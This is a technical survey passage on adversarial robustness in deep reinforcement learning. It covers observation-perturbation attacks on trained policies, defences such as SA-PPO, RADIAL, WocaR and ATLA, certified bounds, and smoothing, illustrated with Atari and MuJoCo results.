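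Even where the assumption holds, it applies to the exact optimum, which training doesn't reach. Li and colleagues describe a task in which a learned Q-function can be arbitrarily close to Q* on average and still have a harmful observation within ε of almost every state. The errors occupy so little of the state space that they barely lower the return when there is no attack. Limiting the largest error instead of the average confines the vulnerable states to a strip about 2ε wide. Standard DQN training reduces the average error, which may help explain why its policies are so fragile. When Li and colleagues trained a DQN to reduce an approximation of the largest error, its returns on four Atari games were almost the same with and without an attack.

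Trained policies don't usually achieve both optimality and adversarial robustness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained against the strongest adversary had less than half the clean return of standard policies on three of four simulated robot tasks.

### Six attacks on a fixed policy

Researchers estimate the worst case by attacking a trained policy and recording its return. Six attacks have become standard. The simplest adds *random noise* drawn uniformly from B(s), which measures how well the policy performs when no adversary chooses the disturbance.

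The *critic attack* uses the value estimates that the policy's training produced. It looks for an observation that leads the policy to an action with a low Q-value in the true state, by repeating small steps of the form

$$\hat s \leftarrow \text{proj}_{B(s)}\left[\hat s - \eta\, \nabla_{\hat s}\, Q(s, \pi(\hat s))\right]$$

where η is the step size and the projection moves the observation back inside B(s) if it has strayed. The attack fails if the Q-network is inaccurate. PPO causes a further problem because it learns only V, so attackers look for an observation that lowers V(ŝ). As Zhang and colleagues point out, V(ŝ) is the value of being in state ŝ, and the attacker needs the value of taking the resulting action in s. A driving policy that sees a hopeless position may still steer correctly for the real one.

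Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't need the training critic. The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack picks the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far apart two distributions are. They justify this choice with a bound they proved on the return lost for a given change in those probabilities. The attack adds random noise to its steps because the divergence is zero and flat at the true observation, so a plain gradient search would never leave its starting point. However, the biggest change in action may not be the most harmful one. For example, a slight turn of the wheel beside a wall can be worse than braking much too hard on an empty road.

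*Robust Sarsa* learns a new critic for the attack. The attacker runs the fixed policy, records its steps and trains a Q-network to minimize

$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \left[Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2$$

The first sum, in which a′ is the action the policy took next, makes the forecasts consistent with the policy's behaviour. The second penalizes forecasts that change sharply when the action changes slightly, because such jumps are often network errors that would misdirect the attack. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker then uses this network in the critic attack. In one test, a standard policy for the two-legged Walker2d robot scored 4,620 points without an attack and at least 4,469 under random noise, the critic attack and MAD. Under robust Sarsa it scored 914, so testing with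 only the other three would have overstated its robustness.

Robust Sarsa still considers only the next disturbance. Its value estimates come from undisturbed runs, so in effect it replaces Ṽ in the worst-case equation with the ordinary value V. It can therefore miss a mistake that looks harmless but leads to disaster several steps later.

A learned adversary can plan ahead. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a second network on the adversary's own MDP, a method that later papers call *SA-RL*. The network receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the program clips to fit B(s). The attacker must be able to run the policy but doesn't need its weights. The Robust Sarsa attack typically made simulated robots stop moving, whereas the learned adversary made some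 of them run backwards.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an agent that used no neural network and followed the optimal policy for a small grid with a target and several traps. The adversary could shift the agent's observed position by one cell, and it learned to make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy can therefore be vulnerable even when there are no network errors to exploit. If the adversary stays fixed, a policy can do better by remembering past observations and actions. In the grid, a controller with eight internal memory states removed almost all of the attack's effect. A new adversary could adapt to that controller, so some methods alternate between training the policy and training the adversary.

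SA-RL has trouble with images because the adversary must choose a value for every pixel. *PA-AD*, which Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, has two components. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides which way to push the policy's action. An "actor" then uses the policy's gradients to find the observation in B(s) that pushes it furthest that way. In an Atari game, the director has at most 18 joystick moves to choose from. Searching over actions is enough because an altered observation can do harm only through the action it produces. Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director gives the strongest adversary, provided that the actor solves its part exactly. The method needs access to the policy's weights.

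The table shows average returns for standard PPO policies on four walking or running robots. The critic results come from Zhang and colleagues, the PA-AD results come from Sun and colleagues, and the other figures appear in both papers.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
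| Critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The critic attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so surviving it is weak evidence of robustness. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, but it barely worked on Atari games when both had the same number of training steps. It left a DQN's Pong score at 20 out of 21, while PA-AD reduced it to −21, the lowest possible. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level, which is too small for a physical attack.

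The ranking of attacks by damage can also differ between policies trained for the same task. In tests by Li and colleagues, SA-RL cut a standard Hopper policy's return to 79, while PA-AD left it at 823. Against their hardened Hopper policy, robust Sarsa did slightly more damage than SA-RL or PA-AD.

Any return measured under attack is an upper limit on the true worst case, because a better adversary might push it lower. Sun and colleagues tested a policy for the four-legged Ant that had been hardened with the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues. It earned 2,511 under SA-RL, the strongest attack known until then, and −1,296 under PA-AD with the same budget. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers every disturbance in the set, can give a lower limit on the worst-case return.

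### Choosing the perturbation set

The worst case also depends on which observations B(s) contains. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a set of neighbouring states specific to the task, such as those within a sensor's known error. In experiments, researchers usually apply a single budget to every input number:

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

Common values of ε are 1/255 per pixel for Atari games and 0.05 to 0.2 for the rescaled sensor readings of simulated walking robots. If ε is too large, the best policy ignores its sensors, as in the two-state example.

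A single budget treats all readings as equally important. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested this on a standard Hopper policy by adding a constant error to one reading at a time. An error of 0.4 in the body's angle had no visible effect on the return of about 3,550. The same error cut the return to 1,094 when added to the height and to 415 when added to the body's angular velocity. The right budget can also depend on the robot's state, since a robot about to fall is more sensitive to errors than one standing firmly.

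Chen and colleagues therefore give each reading its own limit r_i(s), which changes with the state. The developer sets a tolerance β for the loss of discounted return, and the method looks for the largest limits that keep the worst-case loss within β. An exact solution is impractical because a disturbed policy visits different states from an undisturbed one. They use states from undisturbed runs instead and add a penalty for disturbances that change the policy's behaviour a lot. After further approximations, the limit for reading i is

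$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here g_i measures how quickly the expected advantage of the policy's actions changes with the reading, and M_i is a cautious estimate of how fast the harm grows with the error. Sensitive readings therefore get tight limits. The method estimates the constant κ from undisturbed runs and uses it to scale all the limits to match β.

The experiments compared the two kinds of set on a standard policy and three hardened ones, using random noise, the critic attack, MAD and PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, a uniform budget of ε = 0.15 reduced the standard policy's discounted return of 422 by up to 321. A policy hardened by the 2020 method lost less than 10, so the same ε was a much more severe test for the standard policy. With the new sets and a tolerance of 20, the largest losses for the four policies were between 4 and 20.

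A policy can lose more than the tolerance β. Across 48 combinations of robot, policy and tolerance, the largest observed loss stayed within β in 77% of cases, but one hardened Hopper policy lost 128 points with a tolerance of 40. Discounting can also hide failures late in an episode, which is a serious problem for a machine that has to keep working for hours. Another hardened Hopper policy lost at most 31 points of discounted return at the same tolerance, but its undiscounted return under PA-AD fell from 3,203 to 1,198.

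The method derives the limits from the policy's sensitivity, so they show how much error the policy can tolerate. A developer still needs measurements of real sensor errors to check whether they fall inside the set. The method also limits each reading separately, and Chen and colleagues leave links between readings to future work. Real faults often affect several readings together. A loose motion sensor, for example, could disturb a robot's measured angle and angular velocity at once.

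## Training a policy to act alike on similar observations

If a policy acts almost the same way on every observation in B(s), the adversary can do little harm. One family of training methods encourages this by adding a term to the loss. These methods compute the term from the network itself, so the policy doesn't have to train on attacked episodes.

The more obvious approach is to attack the policy while it trains. Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest form of this, running the critic attack on half the training steps of a simulated Hopper. The resulting policy was no more robust than a standard one, and its return without an attack was 174, compared with 3,168 for the standard policy.

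### How much return a changed action can cost

Zhang and colleagues based their alternative on a theorem about *total variation distance*, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a policy steers left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and an altered observation changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is then 0.2. The theorem limits the return an adversary can take away:

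$$\max_s \left[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{max}$$

V is the value without an adversary, Ṽ is the worst-case value, and R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step.

A policy that sees ŝ in state s behaves exactly like some other policy that sees s correctly, so the proof can use an older theorem that limits how far apart the returns of two policies can be. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the reward a different action can lose immediately, and the much larger second term accounts for the worse states it can lead to.

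The bound is very loose. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the best clean policy loses 10 when the observations are swapped, while the theorem allows a loss of 182. With γ = 0.99, which Zhang and colleagues used, α is about 19,800 times R_max. But no two policies can differ by more than 200 times R_max, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. The bound is useful in practice because it identifies a quantity for training to reduce.

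### SA-PPO and SA-DQN

The theorem uses the largest shift over all states, which nobody can compute for a robot or a video game. Zhang and colleagues replaced this maximum with a sum over the states the policy visits in training. They also replaced total variation, D_TV, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute and still gives an upper bound, since D_TV is at most the square root of half the divergence.

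For continuous actions, PPO draws each action from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the covariance Σ is the same in every state. The divergence then depends only on how far the mean moves, and the penalty in their version of PPO, *SA-PPO*, is

$$\mathcal{R}_{PPO} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

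If the only action is a steering command with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the worst observation moves its mean by 0.1, the penalty for that state is ½ × (0.1/0.5)² = 0.02.

DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the total variation distance is 0 if that action stays the same and 1 if it changes. A quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent no direction to follow. *SA-DQN* therefore penalizes the amount by which a rival action can overtake the original choice a*:

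$$\mathcal{R}_{DQN} = \sum_s \max\left\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \left[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\right],\; -c \right\}$$

Suppose the policy brakes in state s, and on the worst observation braking has a Q-value of 4.7 and swerving has 4.9. The penalty is the difference, 0.2. Once braking's Q-value exceeds every other action's by the small margin c on all observations in B(s), widening the gap further does not reduce the penalty.

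### One training update

For the two-legged Walker2d, an update of SA-PPO runs as follows:

1. The current policy controls the robot for 2,048 steps without any disturbance.
2. The algorithm computes the advantages and updates the value network, as in ordinary PPO.
3. For each recorded observation s, a search looks for the ŝ in B(s) that shifts the action distribution most.
4. The algorithm multiplies the resulting penalty by a weight κ and adds it to the PPO loss.
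5. Gradient descent changes the policy's weights to reduce the total, passing over the data ten times in batches of 64.

The search in step 3 is essentially the MAD attack, but the altered observations never reach the simulator. Like the attack, the search takes ten uphill steps of size ε/10 and adds noise to them. If a sensor reads 0.30 and ε is 0.05, the noise might move the reading to 0.302, and ten steps of 0.005 would then move it to the edge of the set at 0.35.

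A search like this can stop at a local peak and underestimate the true maximum, so a low penalty may mean only that the search failed. The alternative is to compute an upper bound on the maximum and reduce that. Neither method was better on every task. Under the strongest attack tried on the simulated Humanoid, the policy trained with the search scored 6,074, the one trained with bounds scored 4,690, and a standard policy scored 884. On the Atari game RoadRunner, bounds did much better than the search, scoring about 44,700 against 20,402.

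Too strong a penalty makes the policy unresponsive, because a policy that ignores its observations, such as the coin flip in the two-state example, has a penalty of zero. Too large an ε has the same effect, since B(s) may then contain both a clear road and a road with a distant pedestrian, and the penalty discourages the policy from acting differently on the two. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced the disturbances gradually. On Walker2d, ε rose from zero over the first three quarters of training, and on Atari the policy played 1.5 million of its 6 million frames with no penalty.

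### Interval bounds

*Interval bound propagation* takes the least computation to get an upper bound. It replaces each input number with a range, then works out the range of each neuron's possible outputs, layer by layer.

Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1 and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a disturbance the output is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, because x₂ has a negative weight:

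$$2(0.4) - 3(0.3) + 0.1 = 0 \qquad\qquad 2(0.6) - 3(0.1) + 0.1 = 1$$

So the output lies between 0 and 1 for every disturbance in the set. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and the calculation continues through the network to the actions or Q-values.

The interval is exact for one neuron but becomes too wide in later layers, because the method treats neurons as if they varied independently. For example, if a second neuron computes the same value as the first and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up across layers, so deeper networks tend to have looser bounds.

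Zhang and colleagues avoided training with pure interval bounds because other researchers had found them unstable. They used a tighter combination of bounds, which can take about three times as much computation as running the network normally. The tightness of the bounds depends as much on the network as on the method of calculation. For standard policies, even a much tighter method often gave ranges too wide to be useful. Training with the bounds in the loss produces networks for which even bounds that are quick to compute are reasonably tight.

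### RADIAL: penalizing only the harmful changes

SA-DQN penalizes the strongest rival action even when taking it would do no harm. If braking is worth 5.0 and swerving 4.9, it hardly matters which one the policy chooses. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, addressed this with a method called *RADIAL*. It uses interval bounds to find the range of each action's Q-value and penalizes the overlap between ranges in proportion to what a wrong choice would cost:

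$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y D(y) \cdot \max\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(s, y) - \underline{Q}(s, a) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(y)\right)\right], \qquad D(y) = \max\left(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\right)$$

Here a is the action taken, y is any other action, and the bars above and below Q mark its upper and lower bounds. Half of D(y) is a safety margin.

Suppose accelerating is worth 1.0 and each Q-value can move by 2.5 in either direction. Braking then ranges from 2.5 to 7.5, swerving from 2.4 to 7.4, and accelerating from −1.5 to 3.5. Swerving overlaps with braking almost completely, but its term is 0.1 × 4.95, or about 0.5. Accelerating overlaps much less, but its term is 4 × 3 = 12. Training therefore concentrates on preventing disturbances from turning braking into accelerating.

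Because continuous actions leave no list of alternative actions to compare, RADIAL's version for PPO computes the loss under the most damaging action probabilities that the bounds allow. It uses the lowest possible probability for actions with a positive advantage and the highest possible probability for the rest. The training loss is a weighted average of this pessimistic loss and the ordinary one. SA-PPO, by comparison, penalizes every shift in the action distribution, including shifts towards better actions.

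RADIAL also trained faster than SA-DQN. On Oikarinen and colleagues' hardware, RADIAL took 17 hours to train an Atari policy, including an initial phase of standard training, while SA-DQN took 35 hours.

### WocaR: counting later harm

Training a policy to act alike on similar observations does not help much if the policy enters states where even the smallest mistake is fatal. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home, one of which passes right beside a bomb. Both routes earn the same return when there is no attack. Penalizing the policy for acting differently on similar observations makes it swerve less, but on the route beside the bomb even a small swerve ends the episode.

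Their method, *WocaR*, trains a second value network to estimate the return under attack. It first uses bounds on the policy network to find A_adv(s′), the actions an adversary could cause in the next state s′. It then trains the second network, written Q̲, towards the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')$$

Suppose the policy would brake in s′, with a worst-case value of 8, but a disturbance could make it swerve, with a value of 3. Accelerating would be worth −10, but the bounds show that no disturbance in the set can cause it. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Over many updates, this low value reduces the values of earlier states, so the route past the bomb has a lower estimated value well before the policy reaches it.

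The policy's loss then includes an extra term that favours actions with a high worst-case value. WocaR also keeps a penalty on changed actions, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most for the future return. It uses only the steps that ordinary training records, whereas adversary methods that also plan ahead have to run extra episodes to train the adversary. In the Walker task, WocaR's worst-case reward was 20% higher than that of a leading method of that kind, with about half the training steps. The robot trained with WocaR learned to lower its body. The other robot hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues thought might be a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

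In theory, the target gives a lower limit on the worst-case value, because the bounds can only add actions to A_adv. In practice, a neural network learns the estimate from samples and can make it too high or too low.

### CAR-DQN: reducing the largest error

SA-DQN and RADIAL train for return and robustness as separate goals, and the developer has to choose the balance between them. CAR-DQN, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a single goal, based on their argument that the policy that performs best on unperturbed observations can also be the most robust one.

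They start from a Bellman equation in which the policy may misread the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\hat s' \in B(s')} Q\Big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a')\Big)\right]$$

The policy picks its next action from the altered observation ŝ′, but the true state s′ determines the action's value. If no disturbance changes the right action, the equation has the same solution as the ordinary one, Q*. Solving it by iteration is not guaranteed to converge, unlike solving the worst-case equation for a fixed policy. Li and colleagues proved that in smooth environments the iteration still ends up close to Q*.

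DQN already aims at Q*, but it reduces only the average *Bellman error*, the gap between the two sides of the ordinary Bellman equation. Suppose the error is 0.1 in 99 states and 5 in the other. The average is only about 0.15, but an adversary can exploit the bad state repeatedly if it can show that state to the policy when the agent is in any of many neighbouring states. CAR-DQN trains on a computable substitute for the largest error, which is 5 in this example. In a 2025 paper, Li and colleagues make the same change to PPO, replacing an average measure of error in the action probabilities with an approximation of the largest error.

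Even a perfect Q* would be vulnerable when glare or a large GPS error makes a different action look right. In those cases, WocaR's explicit worst-case estimate seems a safer basis for training.

### Certificates for single actions

Training with these losses makes a policy tend to act alike on similar observations, but it doesn't prove anything about the finished policy. The tendency may be weaker on observations that training never covered. Oikarinen and colleagues consider it misleading to call training with bounds a "certified defense", as some researchers do, because the training cannot provide certificates for unseen data.

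A certificate requires a separate calculation on the trained network. For a DQN that picks action a* at observation s, the calculation gives an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all ŝ in B(s), for every other action a. If none of these bounds is above zero, no disturbance in the set can change the action. With continuous actions, some change is almost always possible, so the certificate instead bounds the size of the change.

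The SA-DQN results on Pong show that a policy can tend to act alike on similar observations without being certifiable. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with a gradient search and another with bounds, and both scored a perfect 21 under attack with ε = 1/255. The bound calculation certified every action of the policy trained with bounds, but none of the other policy's. The uncertified policy may be just as robust, but the bounds are not enough to determine whether it is.

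With training on bounds, the share of certified actions was also 100% on Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. If every action in an episode is certified, the return from that starting point is certain. Otherwise, guaranteeing a return requires following every action the adversary might cause. Twenty uncertified steps with two possible actions each give about a million episodes, and on RoadRunner more than half the steps were uncertified. Even on Pong, the guarantee applies only to the starting points tested.

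Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a quicker estimate, *greedy worst-case reward*. At each step it takes the action with the lowest Q-value among those that the bounds cannot rule out. This needs only one episode, but the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest return, so the estimate can be too high. It was too high in 3 of 40 short Freeway episodes at some budgets. In their RoadRunner test, an SA-DQN policy scored 44,300 under a gradient attack, while the greedy estimate was 0. The true worst case could be anywhere in between, since the attack may have been too weak or the bounds too loose.

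Certified bounds can also guide a deployed policy. At each step, CARRL, a 2020 method by Lütjens, Everett and How, picks the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound on its Q-value. Liang and colleagues object that such bounds ignore future attacks, so an action that looks safe now may lead to a state where the policy is very vulnerable.

### Lower bounds on return

A different technique, *smoothing*, can give a lower bound on the whole return. The developer adds normally distributed noise to each observation before passing it to the policy. If the adversary's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy observations are distributed much the same with or without that change, which limits how much the policy's behaviour can change.

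Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this technique to developers who care about bad outcomes more than the average. They score a policy by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where R is the return and β is negative. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so an unreliable policy scores lower. With β = −0.1, a policy that always returns 10 scores 10, and a policy that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability scores 5.7.

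The method runs the smoothed policy many times without an adversary. It then finds the lowest score over all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the observed one. That distance is large enough to include any distribution the adversary could cause. Finding the lowest score is a convex optimization problem with only two unknowns. Allowing a statistical margin for the limited number of runs gives the final bound, which holds with 99% confidence. With 10,000 runs, the margin is about 1.6% of the range of the sampled quantity.

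The guarantee covers the policy with the added noise, so the machine has to run with that noise. The budget ε applies to the whole episode, not to each step. Under one of the two measures of size tested, an adversary with ε = 1 that spread its changes evenly over 400 steps could change each observation by only 0.05.

A more serious restriction is the assumption that the adversary disturbs only the first observation. Earlier work on smoothing had reduced a general adversary to one that uses its whole budget at the start. Li, Panda and Xiang adopt the assumption for a wider range of problems, arguing that an early disturbance affects everything that follows. That is a reason to take early disturbances seriously, but it doesn't prove that later ones do no further harm. The assumption excludes, for example, a sensor that stays faulty for a whole trip.

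The bounds also weaken quickly as the budget grows. For disturbances measured by the sum of their absolute sizes, the relaxed adversary can shift the distribution of episodes by a total variation distance of

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In the Lunar Lander task σ was 0.05. A budget of 0.1 then gives a distance of 0.68, and 0.2 gives 0.95. A distance of 1 would mean no restriction at all, so over most of the tested range, which went up to 1, this bound can promise very little.

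In the experiments, making a policy more averse to risk in training usually improved its bounds, up to a point. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, showed a similar pattern.

A third task, machine maintenance, suggests why. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has worn out completely, and the best policy repairs once wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, so the policy repairs earlier and is more likely to make the same decision when its wear reading is wrong. If the threshold is too low, the cost of needless repairs outweighs the benefit. Risk-averse training thus has the same drawback as a strong penalty in SA-PPO, since both make behaviour more consistent by making the policy respond less to its observations.

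### Disturbances outside the set

A certificate covers only the disturbances in the chosen set. A policy with a certificate for every action at ε = 1/255 has no guarantee if each pixel changes by two grey levels, or if the camera shifts slightly. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that words such as "certified" and "robustness" may sound very convincing to non-experts, and that their own training method, RADIAL, does not address changes in the environment. It may even make policies more vulnerable to some of these changes. In the tests in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), standard policies withstood changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than policies trained with RADIAL or SA-DQN's method.

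## Training against an adversary that alters observations

The penalties in SA-PPO and RADIAL are calculated from the network, so the policy never has to recover from a disturbed action while it learns. Other methods let an adversary alter the observations while the policy acts. Training then includes the consequences of the policy's mistakes, which can teach it to avoid states where a mistake is fatal. In early experiments, however, this training often produced policies that were worse than standard ones.

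### Attacked frames in a DQN's memory

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, ran one of the first experiments, with DQNs that played Pong and Breakout. Once a policy's score was close to its peak, they began using FGSM to alter the frames it received, by at most 0.004 per pixel. When they attacked 20% or 40% of frames, the score fell and then recovered. At 80% or 100%, it did not recover before the experiment ended. A DQN trains on random batches drawn from a replay memory of its past steps. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the policy can adapt only once this memory holds enough attacked frames for the batches to represent the attack. That may explain why recovery was delayed, but not why the score failed to recover at 80% and 100%, where attacked frames build up fastest.

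Policies trained this way withstood later attacks only slightly better than standard ones. Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported that the training raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to +21. They also repeated the training with attacks on half of the frames and tested the result with a stronger attack, which takes ten gradient steps instead of FGSM's one. The Pong policy lost every point under this attack, and it scored only 10.1 without an attack, compared with 21 for a standard policy. On BankHeist, the adversarially trained policy scored 9 under attack, compared with 56 for the standard policy.

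PPO did no better. On Hopper, attacking half of the training steps ruined the policy, and attacking every step cut its clean return to 6. On Walker2d, both attack rates produced policies with negative returns.

### Why the recipe from image classification fails

In image classification, a person supplies the label, so an altered picture of a seven is still labeled "seven". A DQN instead computes its training target from its own Q-value estimates, by adding the reward to the discounted best Q-value in the next state. If the replay memory holds an altered version of that next state, the target can be wrong. For example, if the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the best Q-value is 5 on the true frame but 3 on the altered one, the target is 3.7 instead of 5.5. Later updates pass this error back to earlier states.

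Attacks also change the data a policy learns from, because a policy under attack plays badly and fills its memory with bad play. Altering one picture, by contrast, leaves the rest of a classifier's training set unchanged. A policy that loses every rally in Pong has almost no examples of winning to learn from. Small disturbances also add up over an episode, so an attack of fixed strength tends to be either too destructive or too weak. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adjusts the strength from state to state.

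*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) restores the fixed label by splitting the DQN into two networks. A Q-network learns in the standard way from unaltered frames, so the attack can no longer corrupt the value estimates directly. A second network, the student, plays the game from attacked frames, and its training target is the action that the Q-network ranks highest on the unaltered frame. With attacks in both training and testing, the student scored 32.5 on Freeway, compared with 22.5 for an ordinary DQN, and 191 on BankHeist, compared with 45. The method requires one extra network and one extra update per training step.

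But the student only copies a policy that the Q-network learned without regard to attacks. If the best route in the absence of attacks passes right beside a bomb, the student learns to follow that route more reliably, and nothing in its training favors a different one.

### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues returned to the problem in 2021 with *ATLA*, short for alternating training with learned adversaries. It replaces gradient attacks such as FGSM with the learned adversary of SA-RL, and trains that adversary alongside the policy. Both use PPO, and one round runs as follows:

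1. Freeze the policy and let the adversary alter its observations for a batch of steps. For each step, record the true state, the change the adversary made, and the policy's reward with its sign reversed.
2. Update the adversary, so that the changes that cost the policy most become more likely.
3. Freeze the adversary and run the policy on the altered observations. Record those observations, the policy's actions and its ordinary rewards.
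4. Update the policy, and return to step 1.

The policy and the adversary each get one update per round, so the adversary starts out weak and improves as the policy does. The policy's value network also trains on the altered observations. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they gave it the true states instead. They sometimes had to reward the policy for varying its actions, because it explored too little with an adversary present.

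### Why memory helps

While the adversary is frozen, several true states can produce the same observation, so the policy has to infer the true one. Past observations narrow the possibilities. Suppose a car's position reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, and the car can move sideways by at most 0.1 metres per step. A reading of 0.3 metres right of centre means that the car is between 0.1 and 0.5 metres to the right. If the previous reading was 0.1 metres to the left, the car was then at most 0.1 metres to the right, so it can now be at most 0.2 metres to the right. The previous reading therefore reduces the range of possible positions from 0.4 metres to 0.1 metres.

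Zhang and colleagues gave the policy a memory by using an LSTM, a network that carries an internal summary from one step to the next. Through training, the network can learn to do something similar to the calculation above without being explicitly programmed to do so. Schott and colleagues add that such a network limits the effect of a single bad observation, because each decision is based on a whole sequence of observations.

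The table gives the results for four simulated robots. Each cell shows the clean return followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including 100 to 200 separately trained adversaries for each policy. Because results vary so much between training runs, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies per method and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
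|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Standard PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Training on the critic attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
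| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training on the critic attack kept most of the clean return this time, so the collapse in the 2020 experiments was not inevitable. It still left Hopper and Walker2d less robust than standard training did. Memory alone achieved little, but it made ATLA more robust on all four robots. Without memory, ATLA fell short of SA-PPO everywhere. (Zhang and colleagues write that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but their own figures show otherwise.)

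The best results came from adding an SA-PPO-style penalty to ATLA with memory. The penalty reduces the network's oversensitivity to small changes, while the adversary exposes bad plans, such as the route beside the bomb. The penalty matters most for Ant, whose network takes 111 input numbers, compared with 11 or 17 for the other robots, so an attack can make small changes to far more numbers. A stronger penalty cannot replace the adversary. On Hopper, no strength of SA-PPO's penalty matched ATLA, and the strongest one tried cut the clean return to 1,436.

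ATLA also needs more experience than standard PPO. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for standard PPO.

### Going round in circles

Alternating training need not settle down. In the earlier two-state example, action a is right in state 1, action b is right in state 2, and the adversary can swap the observations. Suppose each learner trains fully before the other takes its turn:

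- The policy starts with the best clean behaviour, a on seeing state 1 and b on seeing state 2, and has a value of 10.
- The adversary learns to swap the observations, and the value falls to 0.
- The policy learns to do the opposite of what it sees, and the value returns to 10.
- The adversary stops swapping, and the value falls to 0 again.

The pair can repeat this forever without finding the policy that ignores its observations and is worth 5 whatever the adversary does. Updating each learner only a little per round, as ATLA does, makes the swings smaller but does not guarantee that they stop.

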